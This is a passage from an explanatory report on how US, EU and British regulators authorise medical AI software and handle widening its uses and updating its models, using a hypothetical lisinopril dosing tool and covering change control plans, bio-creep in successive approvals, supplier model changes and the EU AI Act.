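# How regulators widen the permitted uses of autonomous medical AI in stages

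## How medical software is authorised, and the ways its use can widen

Medical AI systems are computer programs that use a trained model to help diagnose, treat or prevent disease. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which of them a company may sell and for what purpose. An authorisation covers a particular use, often one task for one kind of patient with a clinician checking the result. The company may later want to offer the same program to other patients, use it for another disease, or let it act without a clinician's approval. The regulator then has to decide whether evidence from the first use supports the new one.

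A system's deployment domain is the set of tasks, patients, settings, users and degrees of autonomy that its permission covers. Autonomy is the degree to which the system's output takes effect without a clinician's approval. A regulator can widen the domain in a single decision or in stages. A stage is a period in which the system may operate only within a stated domain and under stated supervision.

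Suppose a company writes a program that proposes new doses of lisinopril, a common drug for high blood pressure. The program bases each proposal on an adult patient's blood pressure from a clinic visit, current prescription and latest blood test of kidney function. A doctor then accepts or rejects the proposal.

### When software counts as a medical device

Whether this dosing tool needs FDA's permission depends on its purpose. Under the legal definition in FDA's *How to Determine if Your Product is a Medical Device*, a product is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, treat or prevent disease. Products that work mainly through chemical action in the body fall outside the definition and are usually drugs. The software's internal workings don't affect the result of this basic test.

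In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded some software that supports clinical decisions from the definition of a medical device. To be excluded, software must meet four criteria, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. It must not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments or patterns from sensors. It must work on ordinary medical information, such as a test result or a treatment guideline. It must support a health professional's decision without replacing or directing that person's judgment. And it must show the basis for each recommendation clearly enough that the professional can review it independently rather than rely mainly on the software. This guidance describes FDA's current thinking and is not legally binding.

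Small differences determine whether the dosing tool is a device. A single blood-pressure reading of 120/80 from a legally marketed cuff is medical information, but a continuous stream of readings from a wearable monitor is a pattern, and software that analyses it remains a device. FDA acknowledges a continuum between the two, so readings a patient takes twice a day at home fall somewhere in the middle. The tool is not a device if it only shows the doctor the current hypertension guidelines that match the patient's record, provided the doctor can see how it matched them. If it names one dose, it gives a specific treatment output, which makes it a device in law. However, FDA does not intend to enforce the rules where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

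Software that gives advice directly to patients is a device, however modest the advice. A company can therefore turn an unregulated program into a regulated one, with no change to its code, by showing the program's advice to patients. FDA judges each function of a product separately, so some functions can be devices while others are not. FDA's *Digital Health Policy Navigator* counts storing, transferring and analysing data as three separate functions.

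### Intended use and indication

A device's intended use is its general purpose as stated by its maker, and it determines the device's legal category. The indication is narrower and specifies the disease or condition the device addresses and the patients it is for. For the dosing tool, the intended use might be "proposing doses of blood-pressure medication to a doctor", and the indication might be "high blood pressure in adults who are not pregnant".

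Some devices have no indication separate from their purpose. FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014) gives the example of a scalpel sold for cutting tissue. A scalpel sold for removing a particular kind of cancerous cell does have a separate indication.

A maker can add a new indication fairly easily if it fits within the device's existing intended use, but not if it creates a new one. FDA considers the intended use new when the change raises different questions of safety or effectiveness, so that comparison with the earlier device no longer means much. In one FDA example, a maker wants to sell a surgical device cleared for ablating (destroying) heart tissue as a treatment for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Although the technology is similar, evidence that a surgeon can destroy heart tissue safely does not show that doing so corrects the rhythm. The treatment also needs a longer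 and more complex pattern of lesions, which adds risk to the heart's own electrical conduction. FDA treats this as a new intended use and requires a full application with clinical evidence.

### The three routes to market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by how much control they need. Class I devices need only general controls, such as registration, record-keeping and good manufacturing practice. Class II devices also need special controls, which can include performance standards, patient registries or surveillance after sale. Class III is for devices that general and special controls alone cannot make safe enough, including those that sustain life or present an unreasonable risk of injury. Most class I devices and some class II devices need no review before sale.

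Most class II devices reach the market by 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the statute. The maker picks a legally marketed device, called the predicate, and shows that the new one is substantially equivalent to it. The two must have the same intended use, but their technology may differ if the differences raise no new kinds of safety question and the evidence shows the new device to be as safe and effective as the predicate. The maker must notify FDA at least 90 days before selling the device, and cannot sell it until FDA agrees. FDA relies in part on its earlier finding that the predicate was acceptable, so the more the new device differs from the predicate in ways that affect safety, the more evidence the maker must provide. Makers cannot show equivalence by combining the intended use of one predicate with the technology of another.

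If no suitable predicate exists, the law automatically puts a new device in class III. Novel devices of low to moderate risk can instead go through De Novo classification. FDA's *De Novo Classification Request* requires the maker to show that general controls, or general and special controls together, give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, and that the probable benefits outweigh the probable risks. The maker must include clinical data where relevant. A successful request creates a new category, and the device can then serve as the predicate for later ones. The first AI dosing tool authorised this way would become the standard of comparison for later ones, including its own maker's next version.

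Premarket approval is the most demanding route, and most class III devices have to take it. The maker must supply enough valid scientific evidence to show that the device is safe and effective for its intended use, rather than rely on a comparison with another device. FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* describes an application containing laboratory studies and clinical investigations, which reports complications, device failures and patient complaints as well as results.

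The company could seek 510(k) clearance for the dosing tool if a device already for sale for the same purpose could serve as a predicate. Without a predicate, it would probably try De Novo, but it would need premarket approval if FDA judged the danger of a wrong dose too great for special controls to manage.

### Locked and adaptive models

All three routes developed around products that stay the same after FDA reviews them, such as catheters. Software is more likely to change, and software that learns is even more likely to.

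A locked model stays fixed until its maker releases a new version, while an adaptive model keeps learning in use. If the dosing tool is locked, every clinic runs the model that the company tested. If it adapts to how each clinic's patients respond, then after six months two clinics may be running different models under one authorisation, and the company's studies describe neither of them. This also makes a 510(k) comparison difficult, because it requires two describable products and one of them keeps changing.

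Locked models have a milder version of the problem, because each new release is a changed product. If every significant improvement needs a new submission, the maker has a reason to withhold improvements or combine them into large, infrequent updates. FDA now lets makers get some changes authorised in advance through a predetermined change control plan, the subject of FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

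Successive locked versions are probably the more common difficulty for now. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents for medical imaging, treats systems that improve themselves through clinical use as a goal that has not yet been achieved. HLTH's *FDA Explores Regulatory Framework for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026) points out that generative systems, which produce free text, can answer similar inputs differently. Even a locked model, whose parameters never change, may therefore not behave like a fixed product.

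### Five ways a domain can widen

Suppose that FDA has authorised the dosing tool for its original job and the company freezes the code, so the parameters, inputs and arithmetic stay the same. The domain can still widen in five directions, each of which changes the consequences of a mistake.

The company might add a new condition, such as heart failure, which doctors also treat with lisinopril. For heart failure, they generally raise the dose towards a set target, as far as the patient can tolerate it, even when blood pressure is already normal. A tool built to reach a blood-pressure goal could calculate the dose correctly for that goal but would stop raising it too early, leaving the patient undertreated.

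Adding a new patient group can be worse. Lisinopril can injure or kill a developing fetus, so the right course in pregnancy is normally to switch to another drug. The tool has no field for pregnancy and can only output a dose of lisinopril. Any dose above zero would be wrong for a pregnant patient, even if the tool performed very well in all the patients on whom the company tested it.

Use can also widen to a new setting or user. In the clinic, a nurse takes the reading with the right size of cuff, and a doctor can see that the patient looks unsteady. At home, the patient takes the reading, perhaps just after climbing the stairs, and types it in. The model receives a number in the same format, without any information showing that it is less reliable. If the proposal goes to the patient instead of a doctor, the software's legal status may also change, for the reason given above.

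With less supervision, proposals start to take effect without a doctor's approval. Zhu and colleagues describe three levels of supervision: the clinician confirms every decision, then reviews the output of an agent that plans and carries out several steps, and finally sees only the exceptions. If, for example, one proposed dose in 100 is wrong and doctors catch nine of every ten errors, one wrong dose per 1,000 proposals reaches a patient. Without the doctors' review, ten wrong doses per 1,000 would reach patients, even though the model's accuracy is unchanged.

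How much safety is lost by removing the doctors' checks depends on how careful those checks were. People tend to over-rely on suggestions from automated systems, which FDA calls automation bias, and FDA notes that this tendency grows when decisions are urgent. If tired doctors were catching only two in ten wrong proposals, removing them would reduce safety far less than expected from the company's paperwork, but only because the tool was already less safe than expected.

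The last way use can widen is through more cases. Suppose 1% of the tool's proposals are wrong and doctors catch nine in ten of those. At 2,000 proposals a year in one clinic, two wrong doses reach patients. At two million across a national chain, 2,000 do. The risk to each patient is the same and the benefits grow in proportion, so volume alone is not a reason to refuse. But with higher volume, a single fault can affect many more patients. One doctor's bad habit affects only that doctor's patients, whereas if a laboratory starts reporting kidney results in different units and the tool misreads them, the error reaches every clinic that uses that laboratory on the same morning.

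Companies will often want several of these changes at once, and the effects multiply. Used by the national chain without doctors' approval, the same software would send out 20,000 wrong doses a year, compared with two at the original clinic.

The older US rules cover some of these changes better than others. FDA's list of the changes most likely to create a new intended use includes a new patient population, a new clinical setting, and a move from performing a function to treating a disease. The list does not name reduced supervision or a larger number of cases. In August 2026, FDA requested comment on a framework that would grade generative AI functions partly by how independently they act, according to FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target*.

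### Why a regulator might choose stages, and what they cost

A regulator who makes a single decision must rely on premarket studies, and studies of ordinary size miss rare harms. A harm that affects one patient in 5,000 has only about a one-in-ten chance of appearing in a study of 500 people, but should appear about ten times among 50,000 patients. If use widens in stages, the first few thousand patients provide evidence that could not have been gathered beforehand, and a mistake by the regulator affects those patients rather than the whole country. A small permission is also easier to withdraw than a large one, because fewer clinics have reorganised their work around the tool.

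FDA aims to decide a De Novo request within 150 review days, but it stops counting while the maker answers a formal request for more information, which the maker has up to 180 days to do. A De Novo request can therefore take about eleven months even when FDA meets its goal. Later widenings may qualify for the quicker 510(k) route if the intended use stays the same. Either way, the company must first gather the evidence for each step, which can easily take longer than the review.

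In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation whose members include device makers, warned that a framework poorly calibrated "in either direction" could delay patients' access to useful tools. Its members have a financial interest in the outcome, but delay can also harm patients. If the dosing tool controls blood pressure better than busy doctors do alone, some people outside its first domain will have strokes it would have prevented while they wait for access.

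## Retrained versions and changes approved in advance

Suppose the company behind the dosing tool retrains its model on two more years of patient records. The retrained version has new parameters, but its deployment domain is no wider. Yet it may propose a different dose for many patients, and the evidence FDA reviewed came from the old model.

### When a software change needs a new application

The maker first decides whether a change needs FDA's permission. For a device cleared through the 510(k) route, FDA requires a new submission if the change "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" or is a major change in its intended use. The rule is broader for devices with premarket approval, whose makers must, with some exceptions, file a supplement for any change that affects safety or effectiveness, even slightly. Makers record changes that don't need permission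 in their own files, and holders of premarket approvals also report them to FDA periodically.

An improvement can meet these tests, just as a fault can. If retraining brings many more patients to their target blood pressure, it has significantly affected the tool's effectiveness, and the company must file. A company that retrained every three months would file four times a year, and with a 90-day notice period it could have the next version ready before FDA responded to the previous filing.

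FDA proposed a way round this in an April 2019 discussion paper. The maker would describe in its original application the future changes and the tests each would have to pass, and FDA would review them all once. The first such plans appeared as early as 2020, according to *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Covington. Congress gave the idea an explicit legal basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the device statute. Under that section, a maker needs no new 510(k) or supplement for a change consistent with a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) that FDA has cleared or approved. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* notes that the device must also remain safe and effective. FDA may set conditions on labelling and on the performance of changed versions,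 and may require the maker to give notice if the device stops working as intended under the plan.

Section 515C covers all devices, with or without AI. It lists only the 510(k) and premarket approval routes, but FDA also accepts plans in De Novo requests. In those cases, it expects to include requirements for the plan in the device's special controls. In FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), the transcript of a webinar for device makers, FDA staff stressed that a plan is optional. A company can instead keep filing for each change.

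FDA issued detailed guidance on plans for AI devices in December 2024. Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, found that it differed little from the April 2023 draft, except that its title now covered AI in general rather than only machine learning. In August 2025, FDA replaced the 2024 guidance with the version now in force. The revision removed references to Biden-era AI policy, according to The FDA Group's *RA/QA News Roll* (2025). As summarized by Brown and Szewczyk (2025) in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, it has the same three-part plan, limits and six example devices as the 2024 text.

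The guidance is only advice, but an authorised plan has legal force. If a maker departs from its plan, the device generally becomes "adulterated and misbranded" in law, and FDA can seize it or seek an injunction. Changing the plan usually requires a new submission. FDA authorises each plan for a specific version of the device, so a company that makes a significant change the plan doesn't cover has to put the plan through review again with the new version.

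The 2024 guidance gives no count of the plans FDA has authorised, but FDA did report that most of the submissions with plans it had reviewed were for devices using machine learning. It also recommends that makers publish a summary of the planned changes, the tests and the results a new version must achieve. The public record may not serve outsiders well. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) cites audits which found that past and current FDA submissions persistently omitted the technical detail needed to judge a model's reliability and its changes.

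### What a plan contains

A plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists the changes, the modification protocol sets out how the maker will build, test and release each one, and the impact assessment weighs their benefits and risks.

For the dosing tool, the description might list three changes. The company would retrain the model once a year to bring more patients to their target blood pressure. It would also accept kidney results from a new make of laboratory analyser, and retrain the model for patients over 80 because the first study included too few of them. These match the kinds of change that FDA considers generally suitable: better measured performance, new sources of the same input, and better performance in a particular subpopulation. FDA wants a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test, so "improve the model" would be too vague.

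The description must also cover how each change will reach users. A person may check and release it, or the software may update itself, which would make the model adaptive. FDA is willing to consider automatic updates but suggests that makers limit them. The dosing tool's plan might, for example, forbid any automatic update that raised a proposed dose by more than a fixed amount. A change can also be global (the same for every clinic) or local (fitted to each clinic's patients). Local changes bring back the problem of clinics running different models under one authorisation, though here FDA has reviewed the method that produced them.

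The modification protocol is the longest part, and it begins with data. The maker has to explain how it will collect new records that represent the intended patients, replace old records as medical practice changes, and determine the right answer for each case, which FDA calls the reference standard. It must keep the test data away from the people developing the model. FDA also advises taking test data from different sites than the training data, since a model can learn practices specific to one hospital and then do badly elsewhere.

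The retraining rules specify which parts of the model may change and what triggers retraining. The trigger might be a date, a set amount of new data, or drift, which is a change over time in the patients, the data or the system's behaviour that alters its performance. Makers should also explain how they will limit overfitting, which occurs when a model learns patterns in its training data that do not hold for new patients.

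The company fixes the test measures, statistical methods and pass mark in advance. It must check that the intended improvement has happened and that nothing else has become worse. FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the last modified version. If the new version fails, the company records the failure and does not release that version. It may test again only if it traces the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan. A determined company could interpret this exception too broadly, and only its own records would show whether it had.

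In the last part of the protocol, the maker describes how it will install the update, tell users what has changed, revise the labelling and monitor the new version's performance in practice. FDA's questions for makers include whether users can read the new labelling before installing an update, whether they can refuse the update, and whether there are criteria for returning to an earlier version.

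In the impact assessment, the maker compares the unmodified device with versions that each include one change. It then considers how the changes affect one another and what their combined effect is. For the dosing tool, retraining for patients over 80 might make its dosing more cautious, while the yearly retraining pushes it towards higher doses to reach blood-pressure targets. Each change might pass its own test, but the two together might still result in too high a dose for some 81-year-olds.

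Approving changes in advance moves much of the checking from FDA to the manufacturer. Under a plan, the company still produces the evidence it would otherwise send to FDA before releasing a significant change, but keeps it in its own quality system, the set of procedures that device makers must follow for design, testing and records. FDA must therefore refuse a plan in a premarket approval application if the company's manufacturing controls break the rules, and it can withhold 510(k) clearance if the failings could seriously endanger health.

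### One change inside the limits and one outside

FDA's guidance uses six hypothetical devices as examples. One is intensive care software that monitors signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan for this device allows the maker to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as sensitivity, the share of real episodes that the alarm catches, stays within a set margin of the original device's.

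FDA uses letters in place of figures, so suppose the original alarm catches 92% of episodes and the margin is two percentage points. The maker retrains the model, and in testing the new version produces significantly fewer false alarms and catches 91.5% of episodes. The half-point drop is an estimate, so whether the version passes depends on the statistical uncertainty around it, in what statisticians call a non-inferiority test. If the range for the true change runs from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 0.6, the version passes because the whole range lies within the margin. If a smaller test gave a range from a loss of 2.3 points to a gain of 1.3, the version would fail, even though the estimate was the same. After a pass, the maker updates the labelling, tells users, files its records and releases the version without asking FDA.

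Another of the six devices analyses photographs of skin lesions for a primary care provider. The plan lets the maker extend it to more phones and tablets if their cameras meet a minimum specification and the software performs as well on them. The maker then decides to offer a version directly to patients, which would tell them to see a dermatologist if a lesion looked malignant. FDA says this needs a new submission because it creates many risks that the plan never considered. Even if the software were just as accurate, a patient might stay at home after a reassuring result that a doctor could have questioned and checked with an examination.

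The table gives the main contrasts in all six examples.

| Device | Change allowed under the plan | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care alarm | Fewer false alarms, with sensitivity inside a margin | Predicting instability before it begins |
| Skin-lesion analysis | More phones and tablets with suitable cameras | Heat-sensing cameras, or a version for patients |
| Ventilator settings | Better settings, site by site, for patients with one condition | The same change, tested against a different reference standard |
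| Shoulder ultrasound aid | More accurate detection of abnormalities | A claim of better performance in a subset of children |
| Feeding-tube X-ray check | Higher sensitivity and more X-ray machines | Detecting a collapsed lung |
| Cancer imaging used with a drug | Faster detection, with accuracy above a set level | New patient groups, or a new dose of the drug |

The alarm's second entry concerns an ability that nobody had planned. The maker retrained the model for another purpose and noticed that it could now also predict instability. The plan therefore contained no method for testing this ability, and the maker could not add the claim without a new submission.

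### How far a plan can reach new patients

Section 515C requires every planned change to stay within the device's intended use. FDA says in its guidance that changes should generally stay within the indication too, because the agency would struggle to judge in advance whether a device would be safe for a different disease or different patients. It mentions one possible exception, for indications that specify use with an additional device or component.

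A maker can therefore use a plan to improve a device for a group that its indication already includes, but normally can't use one to add a new group. In the ventilator example, the maker had too little data at first on patients with a particular condition. The plan lets the maker retrain the model for these patients once it has more data, and release the new version if it meets criteria that include patient outcomes and adverse events. The maker of the shoulder ultrasound aid had a similar improvement for a subset of children whom the indication already covered, but it needed a new submission because it had not put the change in its plan.

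The dosing tool's indication covers adults with high blood pressure, including those over 80, so the company could plan to retrain it for them. Children and pregnant patients fall outside the indication and would need a separate application. This gives the company a reason to seek a broad indication at the start, because it leaves more room for later plans. FDA guards against this by insisting on evidence for the whole first indication, including the groups with the least data.

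### How small declines add up

Fixed tests can still approve a series of versions that get steadily worse. A plan for the intensive-care alarm might compare each new version only with the one before it, using the same two-point margin. If the original catches 92% of episodes, the next version could pass with 90%, the one after that with 88%, and so on. After ten updates, the alarm could catch only 72% and miss 28 episodes in every 100 instead of eight, even though no single update lowered the rate by more than two points.

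That is the most such a rule allows, and a real series would probably decline more slowly. A version that was two points worse would pass a standard test only about one time in 20, but one that was one point worse would pass about 80% of the time if the test measured the difference with a standard error of 0.4 points. Ten such versions in succession would then lower performance by about eight points on average. A larger test would not help, because a version that was one point worse would be even more likely to pass.

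Researchers on drug trials call this process bio-creep, which can occur when each new drug only has to be about as good as the last one approved. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied it for updates to medical AI. They compared several rules for approving new versions of a simulated program that sorted patients into two groups. An update was acceptable if it improved either sensitivity or specificity (the share of healthy patients the program correctly clears) and lowered the other by no more than five points.

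In one simulation, each proposed version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, with the measure that got worse alternating between versions. Every step was acceptable by that definition, and the company could truthfully advertise that each version improved one measure. But after two steps both measures were 1.25 points lower, and after ten both would be 6.25 points lower. Bio-creep occurred consistently when the rule compared each version only with its predecessor.

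A company could produce such a series without bad intentions. It might drop some inputs to make the product cheaper or easier to explain, or train repeatedly on data that no longer resemble its patients. Feng and colleagues also note that makers of medical products have sometimes introduced changes of no benefit to patients for financial reasons, such as making a product harder for competitors to match. The results on decline come from simulations, so they show that a rule permits it, but not that it has happened to any device on the market.

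### Comparing each version with the right predecessors

One remedy is to compare every version with the original. In the alarm example, no version could then fall more than two points below 92%, no matter how many updates came before it. FDA's own example sets the margin this way.

Comparing new versions only with the original protects the starting level of performance but not later gains. Feng and colleagues simulated a company whose versions improved for 15 periods and then alternated between ten periods of decline and ten of improvement. Comparison with the original alone gave the worst results of the rules they discuss for this case. It behaved much like approving everything, because the original was by then so far behind that almost any version could match it. Comparison with the latest version did better here, although it had failed in the earlier simulation.

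FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original and its immediate predecessor. This is safer than either comparison alone, but it can still allow improvements to be lost. Suppose an alarm starts at 80% sensitivity and improves to 90%. Under a two-point margin, later versions could fall to 88%, 86% and so on down to 78%, losing the entire improvement even though each is within two points of its predecessor and none is more than two points below the original. Feng and colleagues prevent this by requiring each version to be acceptable compared with all previously approved versions, so an alarm that had reached 90% could not drop below 88%. One of FDA's questions for makers suggests a similar approach by referring to "previously validated versions, including the original version". But FDA sets no general statistical rule, and the maker proposes the margin.

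A similar chain can form from one product to another. When a company bases a 510(k) submission on a predicate that has a change plan, it must compare its device with the predicate as it was before any changes under the plan, so the comparison is with a version that FDA reviewed. But once FDA clears a later submission that includes the changes, the changed version can itself become a predicate, and new devices can be compared with that version instead.

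### Error budgets and fresh test data

Even a good test sometimes passes a bad version by chance. If a test wrongly passes 5% of the versions it should reject, and a company submits ten such versions, the chance that at least one gets through is about 40%. Local updates make this problem worse, because a plan that fitted a separate version to each of 100 hospitals would need 100 tests for every round of updates.

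Under one of the rules that Feng and colleagues propose, the regulator limits the expected number of bad approvals over a certain period, and every test uses up part of that limit. Their simulations set the limit at 0.2 expected bad approvals over 15 periods. Spread evenly over 15 tests, that allows each one an error rate of about 1.3% instead of 5%. To keep an 80% chance of getting a good update approved under the stricter standard, a company would need about 50% more patients in each test.

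If the budget had to last forever, it would eventually run out and the company could release nothing new, so the rule returns the allowance for old tests once they fall outside the period. A more generous version gives the company more allowance whenever a new model proves definitely better than the last model that earned extra allowance. Approval alone earns nothing extra, because a company could then build up allowance by switching back and forth between two equivalent models. In the simulations, both kinds of budget controlled bio-creep without much reducing the approval of real improvements.

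These guarantees depend on testing each version on data that nobody has used before. Suppose a company tests 20 retrained models on the same 500 cases, and each model's true accuracy is 90%. If the models' errors were unrelated, the best one would score about 92.5% on average by chance, and the company might release it as a 2.5-point improvement that did not exist. Models trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes, so the real effect would be smaller, but it grows with each reuse of the test set. FDA asks makers who plan to reuse test data how they will prevent this.

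Fresh data are hard to collect. If two versions of the alarm disagreed on 6% of episodes, measuring the difference in their performance with a standard error of 0.4 points would take about 3,750 new episodes for every update. It can also take years to learn the right answer. Feng and colleagues give the example of a blood test for early signs of cancer, whose developers were checking results against diagnoses made over the following 30 months. The test result may also change what doctors do, and then nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

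The method also assumes that the patients and the source of data stay much the same, which is least likely over the long periods in which bio-creep develops. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) looks for approval rules that still limit errors when the data shift. Feng and colleagues deal only with software that informs a decision and that regulators judge by the accuracy of its predictions. They leave out software that prescribes treatment, such as the dosing tool, which should be judged by what happens to patients. A company could apply the same reasoning to strokes or kidney injuries, but these are much rarer than wrong predictions, so each test would need far more people.

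### When a supplier changes the underlying model

A change plan assumes that the maker decides when its model changes, but this is not always true of products built on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that another company trains and supplies. Suppose the dosing tool uses one to read doctors' notes for side effects, such as the dry cough that lisinopril can cause. The supplier installs a new version that no longer counts an "occasional tickle in the throat" as a cough. The tool then proposes higher doses for some patients who should probably switch to another drug, and the dosing company may not know that the model has changed.

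Retraining is only one way for a supplier to change a model. Afdideh and colleagues catalogue 48 techniques for altering one after its first training. Some change the model's standing instructions, or the documents it consults before it answers, without altering its parameters. Others edit particular facts or behaviours with very little computing power. A contract that required the supplier to announce only retrained versions would not cover many of these changes. Afdideh and colleagues do not treat every such change as needing a regulator's approval, since that depends on the product's purpose and the risk to patients.

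FDA raised the problem in its August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices, which sets no policy. According to Covington, FDA holds that the device maker must evaluate the finished device, whoever supplied the model inside it. FDA asked for comments by October 19 on how makers could detect and respond to suppliers' updates, for example through contracts and technical controls.

The simplest contract would keep the dosing company on one fixed version of the model and require notice before the supplier withdrew it. As a technical control, the company might send the same few hundred sample notes to the model every day and halt the tool if the answers shifted by more than their normal variation. This would catch the change in the example within a day, but the company would still need fresh test data to establish that the new model was safe. The replacement would also be hard to cover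 in a change plan, because the plan must describe specific changes and the company may know little about a model its supplier has not yet built.

FDA also suggested a voluntary Foundation Model Device Master File. A supplier would give FDA information about its model, perhaps as a model card, a short document on the model's training, performance and limits. Device makers could refer to the file in their own applications with the supplier's permission. The supplier could show FDA details that it would not give its customers, and FDA would not have to gather the same facts from every company that used the model.

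The file would help most with a first application. FDA could learn from it how the supplier had trained the model, but not how a new version would read notes about coughs inside this particular tool. The file would help with updates only if suppliers revised it before each release and told the device makers, and suppliers have little reason to do so under a voluntary scheme if medicine is a small part of their business. The dosing company could more easily protect itself by running its own copy of a model with downloadable weights, which no supplier can alter remotely. It would have to maintain that copy, however, and would not receive the supplier's improvements automatically.

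Sometimes the customer changes the model. The FDA Group describes a petition about models that interpret images and text, which companies may sell expecting each hospital to train them further on its own data. The petition asks whether such a model needs FDA's permission before sale, and whether it is a component or a finished device. If FDA calls it a component, whoever completes the device would presumably have to test the final version, and that could be a hospital that has never made a medical device.

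## European, British and international rules on changed systems

In the European Union, a hospital that retrains a medical AI system on its own data can become legally responsible for the system, as if it had made the product. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law covering AI in many industries, gives this responsibility to anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system. EU device law and British law use other tests, so a company that sells one model in several markets may need permission for an update in one but not another.

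### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

Under Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act, a change to a system is a substantial modification if it meets two conditions. First, the provider (usually the maker) did not foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment, the check before sale that a product meets the law's requirements. Second, the change either affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on accuracy and human oversight, or alters the system's intended purpose. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after any substantial modification, even if the system stays with its current user.

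Article 43(4) also contains an exemption that resembles a US change plan. If a system continues to learn after sale, changes to the system and its performance are not substantial modifications, provided that the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation for the first assessment. As worded, this covers adaptive models, so a provider that retrains a locked model has to rely on the definition of substantial modification, which excludes changes the provider foresaw or planned. The result should usually be the same, but the Act gives far less detail than FDA's guidance on how the provider must test each change.

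Read literally, the definition of a substantial modification would let a company mention a future extension to new patients, such as children, in the first assessment and later widen the intended purpose to include them without making a substantial modification. However, the Act's preamble calls for a new assessment when the intended purpose changes, and exempts only changes to the algorithm and its performance that were part of the first assessment. The preamble's reading is probably safer, because under the literal one a company could offer a sentence about future plans in place of evidence.

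### Significant change, and who reviews it

In the EU, medical device makers apply to a notified body for review, not to a central agency like FDA. Notified bodies are organisations, often private companies, that national authorities have designated to assess products. The EU's Medical Device Regulation puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher, so most medical AI needs a notified body's review. The maker must tell the notified body about planned changes to the approved design or intended purpose, and the body decides what further evidence to assess. For the highest-risk devices, the maker needs the body's approval for any change that could affect safety or performance.

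The term "significant change" applies more narrowly, to devices that still have certificates under the older EU directives. Makers may keep selling these devices for a transitional period as long as they make no significant change to the design or intended purpose. After such a change, the device needs a certificate under the current regulation. EU guidance treats extending the intended purpose as a significant change, but not restricting it. A change to the algorithm can also be significant.

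The AI Act adds a second test for medical AI. A system counts as high-risk if the device rules require a notified body to review it. The same body then checks the AI Act's requirements in the same procedure, provided it has shown that it is competent to do so. Unlike the AI Act, the device regulation has no exemption for changes planned in advance. A yearly retraining that the maker described at the start might therefore be exempt from the AI Act's test but still need the notified body's attention as a design change.

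### When the AI Act's duties begin

The high-risk duties do not yet apply to medical devices. They were due to start in August 2027, but an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. According to the European Parliament's summary, the duties will apply to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, and the delay allows time to prepare the necessary standards and support. HaystackID's *Council Clears the AI Act Rewrite as the Enforcement Clock Keeps Ticking* confirms that these products include medical devices.

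The Act's duties apply to a system already on sale when they begin only if its design later changes significantly. A maker could therefore keep an older product outside the Act for years by avoiding such changes. This gives makers a reason to launch before the deadline and then delay improvements.

The device rules may also change before 2028. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a reform that would move medical devices to a part of the AI Act's annex where most of the high-risk duties do not apply directly. The European Parliament's public health committee largely kept the proposal, with some changes, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The full Parliament and the member states' governments must also agree before the reform becomes law. If they keep the transfer and finish in time, device makers may never face the substantial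 modification test.

### Change plans in British law

Great Britain's device law is still based on the older EU directives, while Northern Ireland follows the current EU regulations. In Great Britain, Approved Bodies do the work of the EU's notified bodies, and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces the law. Annexes to the directives set out the principle that a significant change needs reassessment. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) calls the framework "fragmented, dated, and challenging to interpret consistently". Many manufacturers consult newer EU guidance instead of the older guidance that still applies in Britain, and Approved Bodies often decide case by case whether a change is significant.

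The MHRA supports predetermined change control plans and drew up five guiding principles for them with the FDA and Health Canada. British law did not provide for such plans when the MHRA published draft regulations in 2026 to introduce them. Once an Approved Body had approved a plan, the manufacturer could make the changes in it without full re-certification, according to Latham & Watkins' *MHRA Publishes Draft Amendment to the UK Medical Devices Regulations*. The draft leaves out products that Approved Bodies do not review, including class I devices and many laboratory tests.

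Britain's draft regulations would let manufacturers use approvals from the United States, Canada or Australia to enter the British market. For software, an Approved Body would still check whether differences between Britain and the approving country could make the device less safe or effective, and whether any change plan was appropriate, even if FDA had already accepted the plan (MHRA, *Questionnaire on the Impacts of The Medical Devices (Amendment) Regulations 2026*, 2026).

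An independent commission set up by the MHRA recommended staged authorisations for new AI models, comparing them to the L-plates that British learner drivers display, according to MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). A company would first deploy its model under close supervision, and would receive fuller authorisation after showing that the model was safe in real use. The commission also found that the current framework makes timely model updates difficult, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. In October 2026, the government accepted all 44 of the commission's recommendations, according to *UK Regulator MHRA Takes AI and MedTech Agenda to AdvaMed 2026* (2026). Accepting them commits the government to the policy but does not change the law.

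### What the AI Airlock tested

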